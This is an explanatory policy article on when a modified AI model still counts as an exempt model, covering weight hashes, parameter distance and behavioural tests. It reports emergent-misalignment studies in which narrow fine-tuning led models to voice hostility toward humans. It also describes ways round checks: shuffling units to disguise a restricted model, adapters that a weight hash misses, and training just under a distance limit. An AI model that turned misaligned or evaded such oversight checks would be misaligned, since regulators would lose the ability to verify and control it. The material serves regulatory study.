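# When a modified AI model is still the same exempt model: tests of identity and lineage

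## Exempt models and the changes made to them

A licensing regime for frontier AI is a body of law that requires developers to get a government's permission before they train, release or export the most capable general-purpose models. Many models will already exist when such a regime takes effect, and lawmakers can exempt them from some or all of the new rules. A model excused in this way is called an exempt model (the older word is "grandfathered"), and the date before which it must have existed, or been on the market, is the cut-off date.

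Developers usually modify their models to correct faults, add skills or shrink them to fit cheaper machines, and outsiders do the same to models whose files are public. An exemption therefore needs an identity rule, which determines when a changed model still counts as the exempt one.

### Why a regime would spare existing models

The most practical reason for exempting models is that nobody can take them back. A model is mostly a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are set during training and determine how the model turns input into output. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 AI chips, but running it takes only a few. Once thousands of people have downloaded the file, no authority can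 collect the copies. Models that a developer keeps to itself are not much easier to take back, since ordinary training already spreads copies over many chips. A state could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it to a rival.

Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, have so far escaped US export restrictions because their distribution can't practically be controlled after publication. According to Hess (2026) in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, American open-weight models also reportedly fall outside the Trump administration's review of new frontier models.

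Exempting existing models also protects their users. Barnett expects society to grow dependent on AI systems, and would let people keep running existing ones under a regime of restraint to limit its material and political burdens. A small example of such burdens came in June 2026, when the US government barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models and the company responded by cutting off every customer's access to them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warned businesses that had built the models into their own tools to expect interruptions. Those customers could still switch to Anthropic's other models, but they would have no such option under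 a regime that withdrew every existing model.

Lawyers would also argue that rules should not apply retroactively. A developer cannot apply for permission to start a training run it finished last year, and the EU's AI Act gives developers extra time to comply for general-purpose models already on the market. This argument is weaker for duties a developer can still perform, such as testing a finished model for dangerous abilities, which is one reason to exempt old models from only some rules.

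However, Barnett's case for sparing existing systems assumes that they are not catastrophically dangerous. Barnett also counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if someone could modify it into a dangerous one. On that definition, what people may do to a model after the cut-off date matters as much as whether it is harmless on that date.

### How an identity rule can fail

If the exemption covers only the exact file that existed on the cut-off date, the first bug fix ends it. A developer that discovers a security hole must then either leave it open or go through licensing, and some will leave it open. Regulators presumably want such holes fixed. According to DW, one condition the US Commerce Department set when it lifted its controls on the two Anthropic models was that the company proactively detect and address security risks. Some of these repairs change only the software around a model,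 but others require retraining it.

If the exemption covers whatever the developer calls a version of the old model, the developer can take the exempt weights, train them further with more computing power than the original training used, and release a new frontier model under the old name without a licence.

This second failure gets worse with time. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that models would keep improving under a cap on training compute because data and algorithms improve. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If even the lowest figure applied to retraining old models, a fixed compute allowance could achieve after two years what takes nine times as much compute today. The 2025 draft international agreement that both writers build on limits post-training of older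 models, but a limit in FLOP (floating-point operations, the unit of training compute) does not shrink automatically as methods improve.

### Control of named models in the United States

The United States already has something close to licensing, without a licensing statute. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, according to the think tank Center for American Progress in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for an individual licence before exporting "the Mythos or Fable models" or opening them to any foreign person, as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). On 26 June he waived the licence for Mythos 5 alone, and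 only for listed organisations and for foreign staff, while reserving the right to change the terms, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The controls on both models ended the following week. OpenAI also held back the general release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and officials approved access customer by customer, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*; clearance for a broad launch came in July. In August the administration completed a "voluntary" review framework but did not publish it, and in mid-October Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unknown which models the framework covers. Both the Center for American Progress and the policy group ARI, in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, call the result de facto licensing.

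A control on a named model has the same problem as an exemption for an old one. Lutnick's phrase "the Mythos or Fable models" includes no version number and leaves unclear whether a retrained successor sold under another name would also need a licence.

### What a model consists of

Besides its weights, a working language model has an architecture, a tokenizer and a configuration. The architecture is the plan of the calculation, which sets how many layers there are, how wide each one is and how they connect. The tokenizer cuts text into tokens (short words or pieces of words) and gives each a number. The configuration is a small file of settings, such as the number format of the weights and the longest text the model accepts. All four parts depend on one another. For example, the same weights produce nonsense with a different tokenizer, because each number stands for a different piece of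 text.

The product that people use combines a model with standing instructions, filters, search tools and a routing system that decides which model answers which query. Of Anthropic's two restricted models, Mythos 5 is "the same underlying model as Fable 5", in Anthropic's words, with the safeguards lifted in some areas. Fable 5 also uses a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer questions on certain sensitive topics. Lutnick's June waiver lifted the restrictions on one name but not the other, though the underlying model was the same. Greenberg Traurig therefore advised companies to check aliases, routing and fallback behaviour as well as model names.

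### Training, compute and Model M

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text. Along the way the developer saves checkpoints, copies of the weights at one moment. A standard estimate of the compute that this stage takes is

C = 6 × N × D

where C is the number of FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from simple counting. To process one token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to correct the weights afterwards costs about 4 more. For architectures that use only part of their weights on each token, N counts only that part.

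Take an invented example, Model M, which its developer finished before the cut-off date. It has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens, so

C = 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

At 16 bits per weight, M fills about 140 gigabytes. Inspectors compare later versions with the final checkpoint, as registered with the regulator. Resuming pretraining on another 1.5 trillion tokens would add 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the original pretraining compute. Most changes to a finished model take far less compute than that.

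| Change | What the developer does | Effect on Model M |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains the finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples | With 1 billion tokens, costs about 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, one part in 15,000 of the original; can shift every weight slightly |
| Low-rank adapters | Freezes the weights and trains pairs of thin matrices, whose product adds a correction to them | For a block of 8,192 × 8,192 weights (67 million), an adapter of rank 16 has about 262,000 numbers; the original file can stay untouched |
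| Reinforcement learning | Has the model produce answers, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers likelier | Keeps its size; the formula leaves out the cost of producing the answers, about 2 FLOP per parameter per token |
| Quantisation | Rounds the weights to fewer bits | From 16 bits to 4, shrinks the file to about 35 gigabytes; rewrites almost all of it, often with little change in behaviour |
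| Pruning | Deletes weights, or whole layers, that seem to matter least | Leaves fewer working parameters; cutting layers also changes the architecture |
| Merging | Combines the weights of two or more models by arithmetic, such as averaging | Gives the result several parents, for almost no training compute |
| Distillation | Trains another model to imitate M's outputs | Leaves M as it was; the imitator need not contain any of M's weights or share its architecture |

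The size of a change to a model's file is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour changes. Quantisation alters nearly every byte, but users may find the effect hard to notice. A brief fine-tuning run that changes the weights very little can be enough to stop a model from refusing dangerous requests.

### Being one thing and being alike

Philosophers distinguish two senses of "the same" that both apply to models. Qualitative identity means being exactly alike, as two new coins from one mint are. Numerical identity means being one and the same thing, as a pensioner is the same person as the child in an old photograph, though the two hardly look alike. An exemption that follows a model through its repairs seems to depend on numerical identity, but much of what an inspector can measure is qualitative similarity.

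A model is a pattern that can have many copies. M's weights are one sequence of 70 billion numbers, however many servers hold it, just as "the" is one word however often it appears on a page. Wiping one server does not destroy M, and copying the weights to another does not create a second model. The exemption has to belong to the pattern, because otherwise every downloaded copy would need its own exemption.

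If a model M is a sequence of numbers, changing even one number produces a different sequence, so a patched M is never strictly the same as M. An engineer who calls it "the same model" must mean something with a history, like a company or a ship, whose numbers can change over time. The Ship of Theseus, whose owners replace it plank by plank, is a puzzle about things of this sort. Unlike ships, models also branch easily. If one firm tunes a copy of M for legal work and another tunes a copy for chemistry, the results differ from each other, so they cannot both be the same model as M, and neither has the better claim. A lawmaker can still exempt both, but only because they descend from M or resemble it, and must then specify how close the descent or resemblance has to be.

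Reddie sees policymakers moving away from artifacts, such as weights and code, towards the question of who may use a capability. An exemption could follow either. It could attach to at least four things:

- A file. The exemption covers one exact sequence of weights, wherever the copies are. This is the easiest version to check, and any retraining ends it.
- A developer's product. The exemption covers whatever the firm offers under the registered name. Repairs keep their cover, but so does a wholesale replacement of the weights, while an outsider's unaltered copy of M loses it.
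- A line of descent. The exemption covers models whose weights come from M, through any number of intermediate versions. Both the legal and the chemical branch qualify. So does a descendant with ten times M's training, unless the law adds a limit. A distilled imitator that started from fresh weights does not, however closely it behaves like M.
- A level of behaviour. The exemption covers any model that can do no more than M could on the cut-off date, as judged by a fixed set of tests. The imitator now qualifies, and so does a model that someone trains from nothing years later, at which point the rule has become a capability threshold for everybody and no longer has much to do with which models existed first.

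## Exact copies and near copies: weight hashes and parameter distance

If an exemption covers only one exact file, no one has to judge how similar two models are. The regulator keeps a hash, a short code computed from the weights, and an inspector later checks whether the weights in use produce the same hash. Even a useful repair changes the hash, so the obvious way to loosen the test is to measure how far the weights have moved from the originals and allow small distances.

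### Registering a hash

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code of fixed length, called a digest. The usual choice, SHA-256, produces a digest of 256 bits, or 64 hexadecimal characters. The same file always produces the same digest, and changing a single bit produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same digest, so a match is as good as comparing the files directly.

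For Model M, the invented 70-billion-parameter model, the procedure has four steps:

1. The developer serialises the weights: it writes all 70 billion numbers out as one string of bytes, in an agreed order and number format.
2. It runs the string through SHA-256.
3. The regulator stores the code with the date.
4. At inspection, an inspector takes the weights from the machine that runs the model, serialises them in the same way, recomputes the code and compares.

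Hashing a model takes little computing time. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) puts the time to hash 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each at 50 to 100 hours on ordinary processors. At that speed, hashing M's 140 gigabytes takes 50 to 100 seconds.

It is harder to ensure that the inspector gets the weights that answer users' queries and not a clean copy kept for inspections. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to run the model inside a sealed-off part of a processor. The hardware computes the digest of the loaded weights and signs it together with a random number the verifier has just supplied, so the operator can't replay an old answer.

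A code that reached the regulator before the cut-off date also proves that the weights existed by then, but it doesn't show how they were produced or whether the model was finished. Unless the law accepts only models that were already on the market, a developer could register hundreds of checkpoints from unfinished runs in the last week and decide later which one to build on.

### Hashing in parts, and in secret

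A single code for the whole file gives a yes or a no. A Merkle tree gives more detail. The developer cuts the serialised weights into chunks, hashes each chunk, then hashes the codes in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until one code remains, the root. With four chunks whose codes are h0 to h3,

root = H( H(h0, h1), H(h2, h3) )

where H is the hash function. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking training that a model's owner has outsourced, also hashes each chunk's position number along with its contents, so that nobody can shuffle the chunks unnoticed.

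To prove that the third chunk belongs to the registered model, the developer hands over the chunk, h3 and H(h0, h1). The inspector hashes upwards and checks that the result equals the root. If M's file has 140,000 chunks of one megabyte, the proof needs at most 18 codes, or 576 bytes. An inspector can therefore test random chunks from a running server without reading the whole file. If someone has altered 1% of the chunks, 300 random draws will miss every altered chunk about 5% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning alters almost every chunk, so a few draws would catch it. An edit confined to one chunk will probably go undetected unless the inspector checks the whole file.

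*Sentry* (2025), a system that hashes models on graphics chips, returns a hash for each layer as well as one for the whole model. If two models don't match, comparing their layer hashes shows which layers changed. A developer that retrained only the last few layers could prove that it left the others alone, which a single hash of the whole file can't show.

Developers of closed models will not want to publish anything that helps outsiders identify their weights. A plain hash doesn't let anyone reconstruct 140 gigabytes, but it does let the holder of a leaked copy confirm that the copy is genuine. Small chunks are also open to guessing if they hold predictable values. The standard answer is a commitment, which *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) applies to model parameters:

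C = SHA-256(weights, r)

Here r is a random number that the developer keeps secret. Without r, nobody can test a guess about the weights against C. The developer also can't substitute other weights later, because it would need different weights and a different r that give the same C. At inspection, the developer shows the weights and r to the inspector alone.

### What breaks a match for no good reason

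Many changes to a model's files leave the values of its weights unchanged. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) explain in *modelDNA* that each file in the common safetensors format begins with a header listing the names, number formats, shapes and positions of the blocks of weights that follow. Large models are stored in several such files, called shards. Splitting M into eight shards instead of four changes every file's hash but none of the weights. Converting M from bf16, the 16-bit format most developers use, to 32-bit numbers also changes the hashes but not the values, because every bf16 number has an exact 32-bit equivalent that is stored as different bytes.

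The solution is to hash only the weights, not the rest of the file. The regulator specifies a canonical serialisation, with the blocks of weights sorted by name, one number format and no headers, and everyone converts their models to it before hashing. The specification must also account for less visible changes that software makes. For example, when developers convert Llama-family models to GGUF, a popular format for running models on home computers, the converter reorders rows in the attention layers. Bin Adil and Aamir had to reverse that reordering before they could compare a converted model with its parent.

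No serialisation can undo a conversion that throws information away. Rounding weights before hashing doesn't reliably solve this, because nearly equal numbers can round to different values. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* rounds weights to eight decimal places so that tiny differences between computers don't change the hash, but at that precision 0.123456784999 and 0.123456785001 still round differently. Among 70 billion weights, some will always lie close to a rounding boundary, and the hash changes if even one of them rounds differently.

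### What a hash of the weights leaves out

A hash can also fail in the opposite way, by matching when the model has changed. M's operator can keep the registered weights but change the tokenizer, edit the configuration or load a low-rank adapter when the model starts. The hash of the original weight file will still match, however much the adapter changes the model's answers.

*Trusted Model Environment* avoids this by computing its model digest over the base weights and the adapter together, and by separately binding the standing instructions to each output. A regulator could likewise register a separate hash for each part, but would then have to decide which mismatches matter. A new tokenizer is a serious change, but an operator may reword its standing instructions every week, and an exemption that lapsed each time would be useless.

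### Three ways to measure closeness

The commonest measure of how far training has moved a model is the relative distance. *Reuse or Relearn?* (2026), a study of models for satellite images, defines it for one block of weights as

relative distance = ‖new − old‖ / ‖old‖

where the bars mean the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. Suppose a block has only two weights, 3 and 4, and training changes them to 3 and 4.5. The old length is 5, the change has length 0.5, and the relative distance is 10%.

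Cosine similarity compares the directions of two sets of weights and ignores their lengths. It multiplies the sets entry by entry, adds up the products and divides the sum by both lengths. In the example it is 27 / (5 × 5.41), or about 0.998. Doubling both weights would give a relative distance of 100% and a cosine of exactly 1. Two unrelated models whose weights have equal length have a cosine near 0 and a relative distance of about 141% (the square root of 2). An inspector would compute both measures for each layer, because an average can hide one layer that has changed completely.

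The rank of the difference is the number of independent directions in which the block has changed. An adapter of rank 16 can change it in at most 16. In *Behemoth* (2026), a study of a small model trained on artificial facts, overwriting one fact changed each block in fewer than 40 effective directions out of a possible 256. Low rank may suggest a small repair, but it isn't enough to establish one.

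Full training rarely looks like that. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that updates from reinforcement learning and preference training reached 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum rank. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) shows that such a count is not very informative. Altaf fine-tuned a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 10,000 instructions and got an update at 97% of full rank, but a matrix of random numbers reaches 99.6%. Stable rank, which gives more weight to the strongest directions, was 4.5 times lower for the same update than for noise. The update therefore had a few strong directions and many weak ones, and a regulator could call it broad or narrow depending on the measure used.

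Rank also doesn't show whether two models are related. Altaf compared the instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 1B, an open model, with the main published version of its base model. The rank of the difference was 4.4 times below that of noise, as in an ordinary fine-tuning update, but the cosine between the two models was 0.00. The real parent was a different checkpoint, which the developer had published only as a side branch, and its cosine with the instruction-tuned model was 0.995. An inspector who relied on rank would have registered the wrong baseline.

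### How far training moves the weights

Altaf measured thirteen pairs of published models, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, adds measurements of two larger models partway through training. Both sets of measurements cover the attention and feed-forward blocks, which hold most of the weights.

| Change | Model | Relative distance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
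| Reinforcement learning through an adapter, 100 steps | A 32-billion-parameter model | 0.015–0.017% | *What Broke & Why* |
| Reinforcement learning on all weights, 200 steps | A 14-billion-parameter model | 0.11% | *What Broke & Why* |
| Reinforcement learning stage | OLMo 2 1B | 0.3% | Altaf |
| Preference training stage | OLMo 2 1B | 0.4% | Altaf |
| All post-training, base to instruct | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.2% | Altaf |
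| All post-training, base to instruct | SmolLM2-1.7B | 6.2% | Altaf |
| All post-training, base to instruct | Qwen3-8B | 8.4% | Altaf |
| Instruction fine-tuning stage | OLMo 2 1B | 9.8% | Altaf |
| All post-training, base to instruct | Qwen3-0.6B | 12.7% | Altaf |
| Heavy further training on code | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 92% | Altaf |
| Heavy further training on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 156% | Altaf |

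The gap between ordinary post-training and heavy continued training is wide enough that a regulator could use it. At 156%, the mathematics model is further from its base than an unrelated model with a weight vector of equal length would be. Cosine similarity still shows that the two are related. It was between 0.20 and 0.60 for the specialist models, and 0.99 or more for the instruct models.

For lighter fine-tuning, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, trained the same models by reinforcement learning and by supervised fine-tuning, with equal amounts of data and equal numbers of steps. Reinforcement learning changed the weights of Qwen2.5-32B by 0.14% and those of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by about the same. Supervised fine-tuning changed them by 0.35% and 0.94% respectively. The paper calculates these percentages by dividing the sum of the absolute changes by the summed sizes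 of the old and new weights together. For small changes, this gives about half the result of dividing by the old weights alone. A law that said "no more than 1%" without giving the formula could therefore leave its limit ambiguous by a factor of two.

Reinforcement learning is hard to judge by these measurements because it can greatly improve a model's reasoning while barely changing its weights. Mukherjee and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained with more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, shares 86% of its weights with its base model. Across the ten models they studied, reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

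Those shares depend heavily on the number format. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that bf16 can't represent a change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight itself, so a weight of 0.5 has to move by roughly 0.002 before its stored value changes. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) compared the same two points in a training run in two formats and found that 0.61% of the stored numbers changed in bf16 and 2.43% in fp16, a 16-bit format with finer steps. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced Mukherjee and colleagues' fixed tolerance with a test for bit-for-bit equality and found lower shares of unchanged weights after reinforcement learning, from 36% to 92%. When they raised the learning rate so that each step was large enough to register, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. If an identity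 rule limited the share of altered weights, whether a model passed would therefore depend partly on rounding.

Distance also does not measure what a change does to a model. Altaf added random numbers to each block of the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, scaling them to the size of the model's real post-training update. Accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%. The real update, which was no larger, produced the working assistant and raised accuracy to 64.5%.

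In another experiment, Altaf trained two copies of a model on the same pairs of good and bad answers, but swapped the labels in half of the pairs for one copy. The weights of both copies moved by the same amount, but the copy trained on the original labels learned to prefer the good answers (65% of the time on fresh pairs), while the other stayed at chance (51%).

### Reordered units

Each layer of a network has many hidden units, which the file lists in an arbitrary order. For example, a small network might have one input, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies the input by its incoming weight and passes on the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The output is the sum of these values, each multiplied by its unit's outgoing weight. Unit A has an incoming weight of 3 and an outgoing weight of 2, while unit B has an incoming weight of −1 and an outgoing weight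 of 5.

If the file lists A before B, its four numbers are 3, −1, 2, 5. If it lists B before A, they are −1, 3, 5, 2. An input of 1 gives 6 either way, and an input of −2 gives 10. The outputs match for every input, yet the hashes differ, the relative distance is 113% and the cosine is 0.36. A layer with 8,192 hidden units can be ordered in so many ways that the count has more than 28,000 digits. Multiplying A's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 also leaves the outputs unchanged, but the relative distance is 433%. This rescaling works only with some types of unit, and not with GELU, a smoother unit that GPT-2 uses.

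Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, shuffled the hidden units in the instruction-tuned versions of four published models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The cosine similarity with the base model fell by more than 93% in every case. For Llama 2 7B it fell by 0.993, to at most 0.007. OpenLLaMA, which another group trained independently on the same architecture, scored 0.089, so by raw cosine it was closer to Llama 2 than the shuffled copy was.

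An inspector can correct for reordered units by matching them before measuring the distance. A program scores each possible pair of old and new units by multiplying their corresponding weights and adding the products, then picks the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. In the example, pairing the units in file order scores 7 + 7 = 14, while pairing A with A and B with B scores 13 + 26 = 39. The best-known matching method, Git Re-Basin, was published by Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa in 2023 for merging separately trained networks. With an added correction for rescaling, it separated related from unrelated models perfectly in all of Thakur and Khoury's tests. It was slow, taking 388 milliseconds for a pair of 30-million-parameter models, and the computation grows with the cube of the layer's width. Newer methods, including Thakur and Khoury's own, compare quantities that don't depend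 on the order of the units, so they don't need to search for a pairing.

How much this matters depends on who gains from a match. A developer that wants to keep an exemption has every reason to leave the units in order, so reordering will mostly be an accident of file conversion, which the developer can explain and reverse. But if the law restricts a named model, as the US controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 did, someone who wants to avoid a match can easily disguise a copy by shuffling its units.

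### Quantised copies

Quantisation changes a model's hash because it rounds almost every weight, and no canonical serialisation can make the hashes match again. Measuring how close the weights are works better. Bin Adil and Aamir found a cosine similarity of 0.998 between Mistral 7B and a 4-bit copy, against 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape.

But a cosine of 0.998 corresponds to a relative distance of about 6%, if the length of the weight vector has stayed the same. That is as far as all of post-training moved SmolLM2-1.7B, and about twenty times as far as the reinforcement learning stage moved OLMo 2 1B. A distance limit strict enough to detect reinforcement learning would therefore also reject plain 4-bit copies, which behave much like the original.

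For quantised models, repeating the rounding is a better test than measuring distance. Many rounding methods are fixed procedures, so an inspector who holds the registered weights can apply the stated method and compare the hash of the result with the hash of the suspect file. If they match, the file is a rounded copy with no other changes. Some methods tune the rounding on sample text, and the developer would have to hand over that text and the settings for the inspector to repeat them.

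### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

The most worrying case for any rule based on closeness is a light, narrow fine-tune that changes a model's general behavior. Betley and colleagues found one in 2025 when they fine-tuned models on 6,000 ordinary coding requests, each answered with code that contained an unmentioned security hole. They then asked the models open questions unrelated to code. Some answers were hostile, and some models' answers included statements about wanting to harm humanity. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

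*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) gives the original rates as roughly 20% of answers for GPT-4o, about 50% for the later GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was absent when the answers contained secure code or when the requests presented the insecure code as teaching material. Training on code was therefore not enough to cause the effect.

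Drake and Eberstadt then used the same data to compare training methods on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B. Each run made one pass through the 6,000 examples, in 750 steps. They asked each model eight open questions, and another model graded the answers. Across four runs of each method, training a rank-32 adapter gave 3.4% misaligned answers in the instruct model, while training all the weights gave 0.3%, no more than the secure-code control could explain. The adapter effect did not appear in one of five repetitions, so it isn't fully reliable even on one model.

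The rank of the adapter mattered too, though in these runs a higher rank also went with further training:

| Adapter rank | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% |
| 32 | 5.1% |
| 64 | 1.3% |

A rank-1 adapter is about the smallest modification anyone can make to a whole model. For an 8,192 × 8,192 block of weights, it consists of 16,384 numbers, compared with 67 million in the block. In this experiment it did the most damage, so a rule that allowed low-rank changes as minor repairs would have allowed it. A hash of the base file would still have matched, because the adapter is stored in a separate file.

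Drake and Eberstadt also tested whether the size of the update explained why full training had not caused broad misalignment. They added a penalty that pulled the weights back towards their starting values. As they strengthened it, the share of insecure code fell from 9.9% to zero, but the share of misaligned answers stayed between 0.1% and 1.1%, so the size of the update did not explain the result. Because the model was not misaligned to begin with, the test can't show that a tight limit on distance would fail to protect a model that was.

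Full training can also cause misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt used bad medical advice instead of insecure code, about 22% of answers were misaligned after full training and 25% to 28% after training through an adapter. The peak at low rank did not appear in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of the same model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found the effect broad but uneven across questions. They could partly predict the later scores from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning, which suggests that the outcome depends on the model as well as on the change. If that is right, the same parameter distance can be safe for one exempt model and unsafe for another, and only tests of behaviour would show which.

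### Who would set the threshold

A legislature can write a hash test into a statute because the test has no threshold to argue about. The law only has to name the hash function, the serialisation and the parts of the model to cover. The test suits the register of exempt models and operators that want to show they have changed nothing. Its weakness is that a security patch to any covered part changes the hash, so the patched model fails the test.

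A distance test needs a ceiling. With a ceiling of 15%, all seven of the base-to-instruct releases that Altaf measured would pass, and the code and mathematics specialists would fail. Every case of reinforcement learning in the table would also pass, as would the copy of Qwen3-0.6B that random numbers had ruined. With a ceiling of 1%, all seven releases would fail and the reinforcement learning cases would still pass. Since no ceiling separates harmless changes from important ones, distance can only serve as a trigger. A developer whose model exceeds the ceiling has to explain what it did or apply for a licence, but staying under the ceiling doesn't remove the need to show by other means that the model behaves acceptably.

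How the distance is measured would matter as much as the limit itself. Altaf left out the embeddings, the table that turns tokens into numbers, although post-training had changed them by 13% in Qwen3-0.6B. The rule would have to specify which blocks count, which number format to use, how to match units before comparing them, and whether the limit applies to each layer or to the average. The distance would also have to be measured from the registered baseline, not the previous release, because many small changes can add up to a large one.

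Developers know their models best, but they have an obvious interest in a generous limit. The licensing agency, or a technical institute working for it, is a more natural choice to set the limit, with access to the weights and a collection of model pairs whose history is known. It should expect developers to train towards the limit once it is public. They could use the penalty that Drake and Eberstadt used, which keeps weights close to a baseline. At full strength, that penalty wiped out the skill being trained, so a model kept under a tight limit may not learn everything its developer wanted to teach it. This would probably be much less of a problem for reinforcement learning, which moves the weights so little.

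## Sameness of behaviour

A copy of Model M that random noise has ruined can fall within a limit on parameter distance, while a 4-bit copy that users can hardly tell from the original can exceed it. A regulator could instead ignore the weights and compare behaviour. A modified model would then still count as the exempt one if it behaved like the registered baseline.

Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) give the fullest treatment of this idea in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models*, an external study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. They ask when a modified model should count as a new one under the EU's AI Act, which places duties on the providers of general-purpose models. They see "no objective and meaningful choice" of the point at which a modified model becomes a distinct one. They offer two ways to measure a change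 in behaviour and leave the thresholds to policymakers. In March 2026, *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* still described the degree of change that creates a new model as uncertain.

### Capability profiles

A capability profile is a short list of scores, one for each broad ability. Pacchiardi and colleagues use four: attention and search; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. The scores come from ADeLe, a set of 16,108 test items. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that ADeLe draws on 20 existing benchmarks. Each item has a rating from 0 to above 5 for how much it demands of each ability.

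To test a model's reasoning at level 4, an evaluator takes the items with a reasoning demand of 4, discards any that demand a level above 4 in another ability, and calculates the share the model gets right. The model's reasoning score is the level at which it would succeed half the time. If M solves 70% of the items at level 4 and 30% at level 5, its score is about 4.5.

The L1 distance between two profiles is the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs:

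d = |old₁ − new₁| + |old₂ − new₂| + |old₃ − new₃| + |old₄ − new₄|

Suppose M scores 3.9, 4.1, 3.7 and 3.9, and a version fine-tuned on mathematics scores 3.9, 4.0, 3.8 and 4.7. The distance between them is 0 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.8 = 1.0. For comparison, a companion study for the Joint Research Centre gives average scores of 3.90 for GPT-4o and 5.33 for o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. If the average of four scores rose by that difference of 1.43, the distance would be at least 5.7.

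A version that gained 0.25 on every ability would also be at a distance of 1.0. The L∞ distance, which takes only the largest difference, is 0.8 for the mathematics version and 0.25 for the other. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer L1 because it counts every change and because successive changes in the same direction add up. If a later update reverses an earlier one, the net distance is smaller than the sum of the steps. A regulator concerned about a large gain in one ability could set limits on both distances.

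Adding the differences assumes that a step is the same size on every scale. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) compared the levels with estimates of how people perform and found that the distance from level 1 to level 5 differs between capabilities. A gain of half a level in comprehension may therefore be a smaller change than half a level in reasoning, though both add the same amount to L1.

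### Agreement on individual questions

The other measure compares the two models' answers question by question. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced it as chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA. It applies to multiple-choice tests:

CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

observed = average over all questions of [p₁(A) × p₂(A) + p₁(B) × p₂(B) + …]

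expected = r₁ × r₂ + (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × average of 1/(n − 1)

Here p₁(A) is the probability that model 1 gives to option A, so "observed" is how often the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answers at random from its own probabilities. The terms r₁ and r₂ are the average probabilities that models 1 and 2 give to the correct option, and n is the number of options. "Expected" is how often two unrelated models as accurate as these would agree. Its first part covers agreement on the right answer, and its second covers agreement on a wrong one. Without this correction, any two strong models would look alike, since two unrelated models with 90% accuracy are both right on 81% of the questions.

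A score of 0 means that the models agree no more than unrelated ones would. Take a test of two questions, each with three options, where the first option is correct:

| Question | M's probabilities | Changed version's probabilities | Sum of products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.6, 0, 0.4 | 0.36 |

Observed agreement is 0.51. Both models assign the correct option an average probability of 0.7, so expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.09 × ½ = 0.535. CAPA is therefore (0.51 − 0.535) / (1 − 0.535), or about −0.05.

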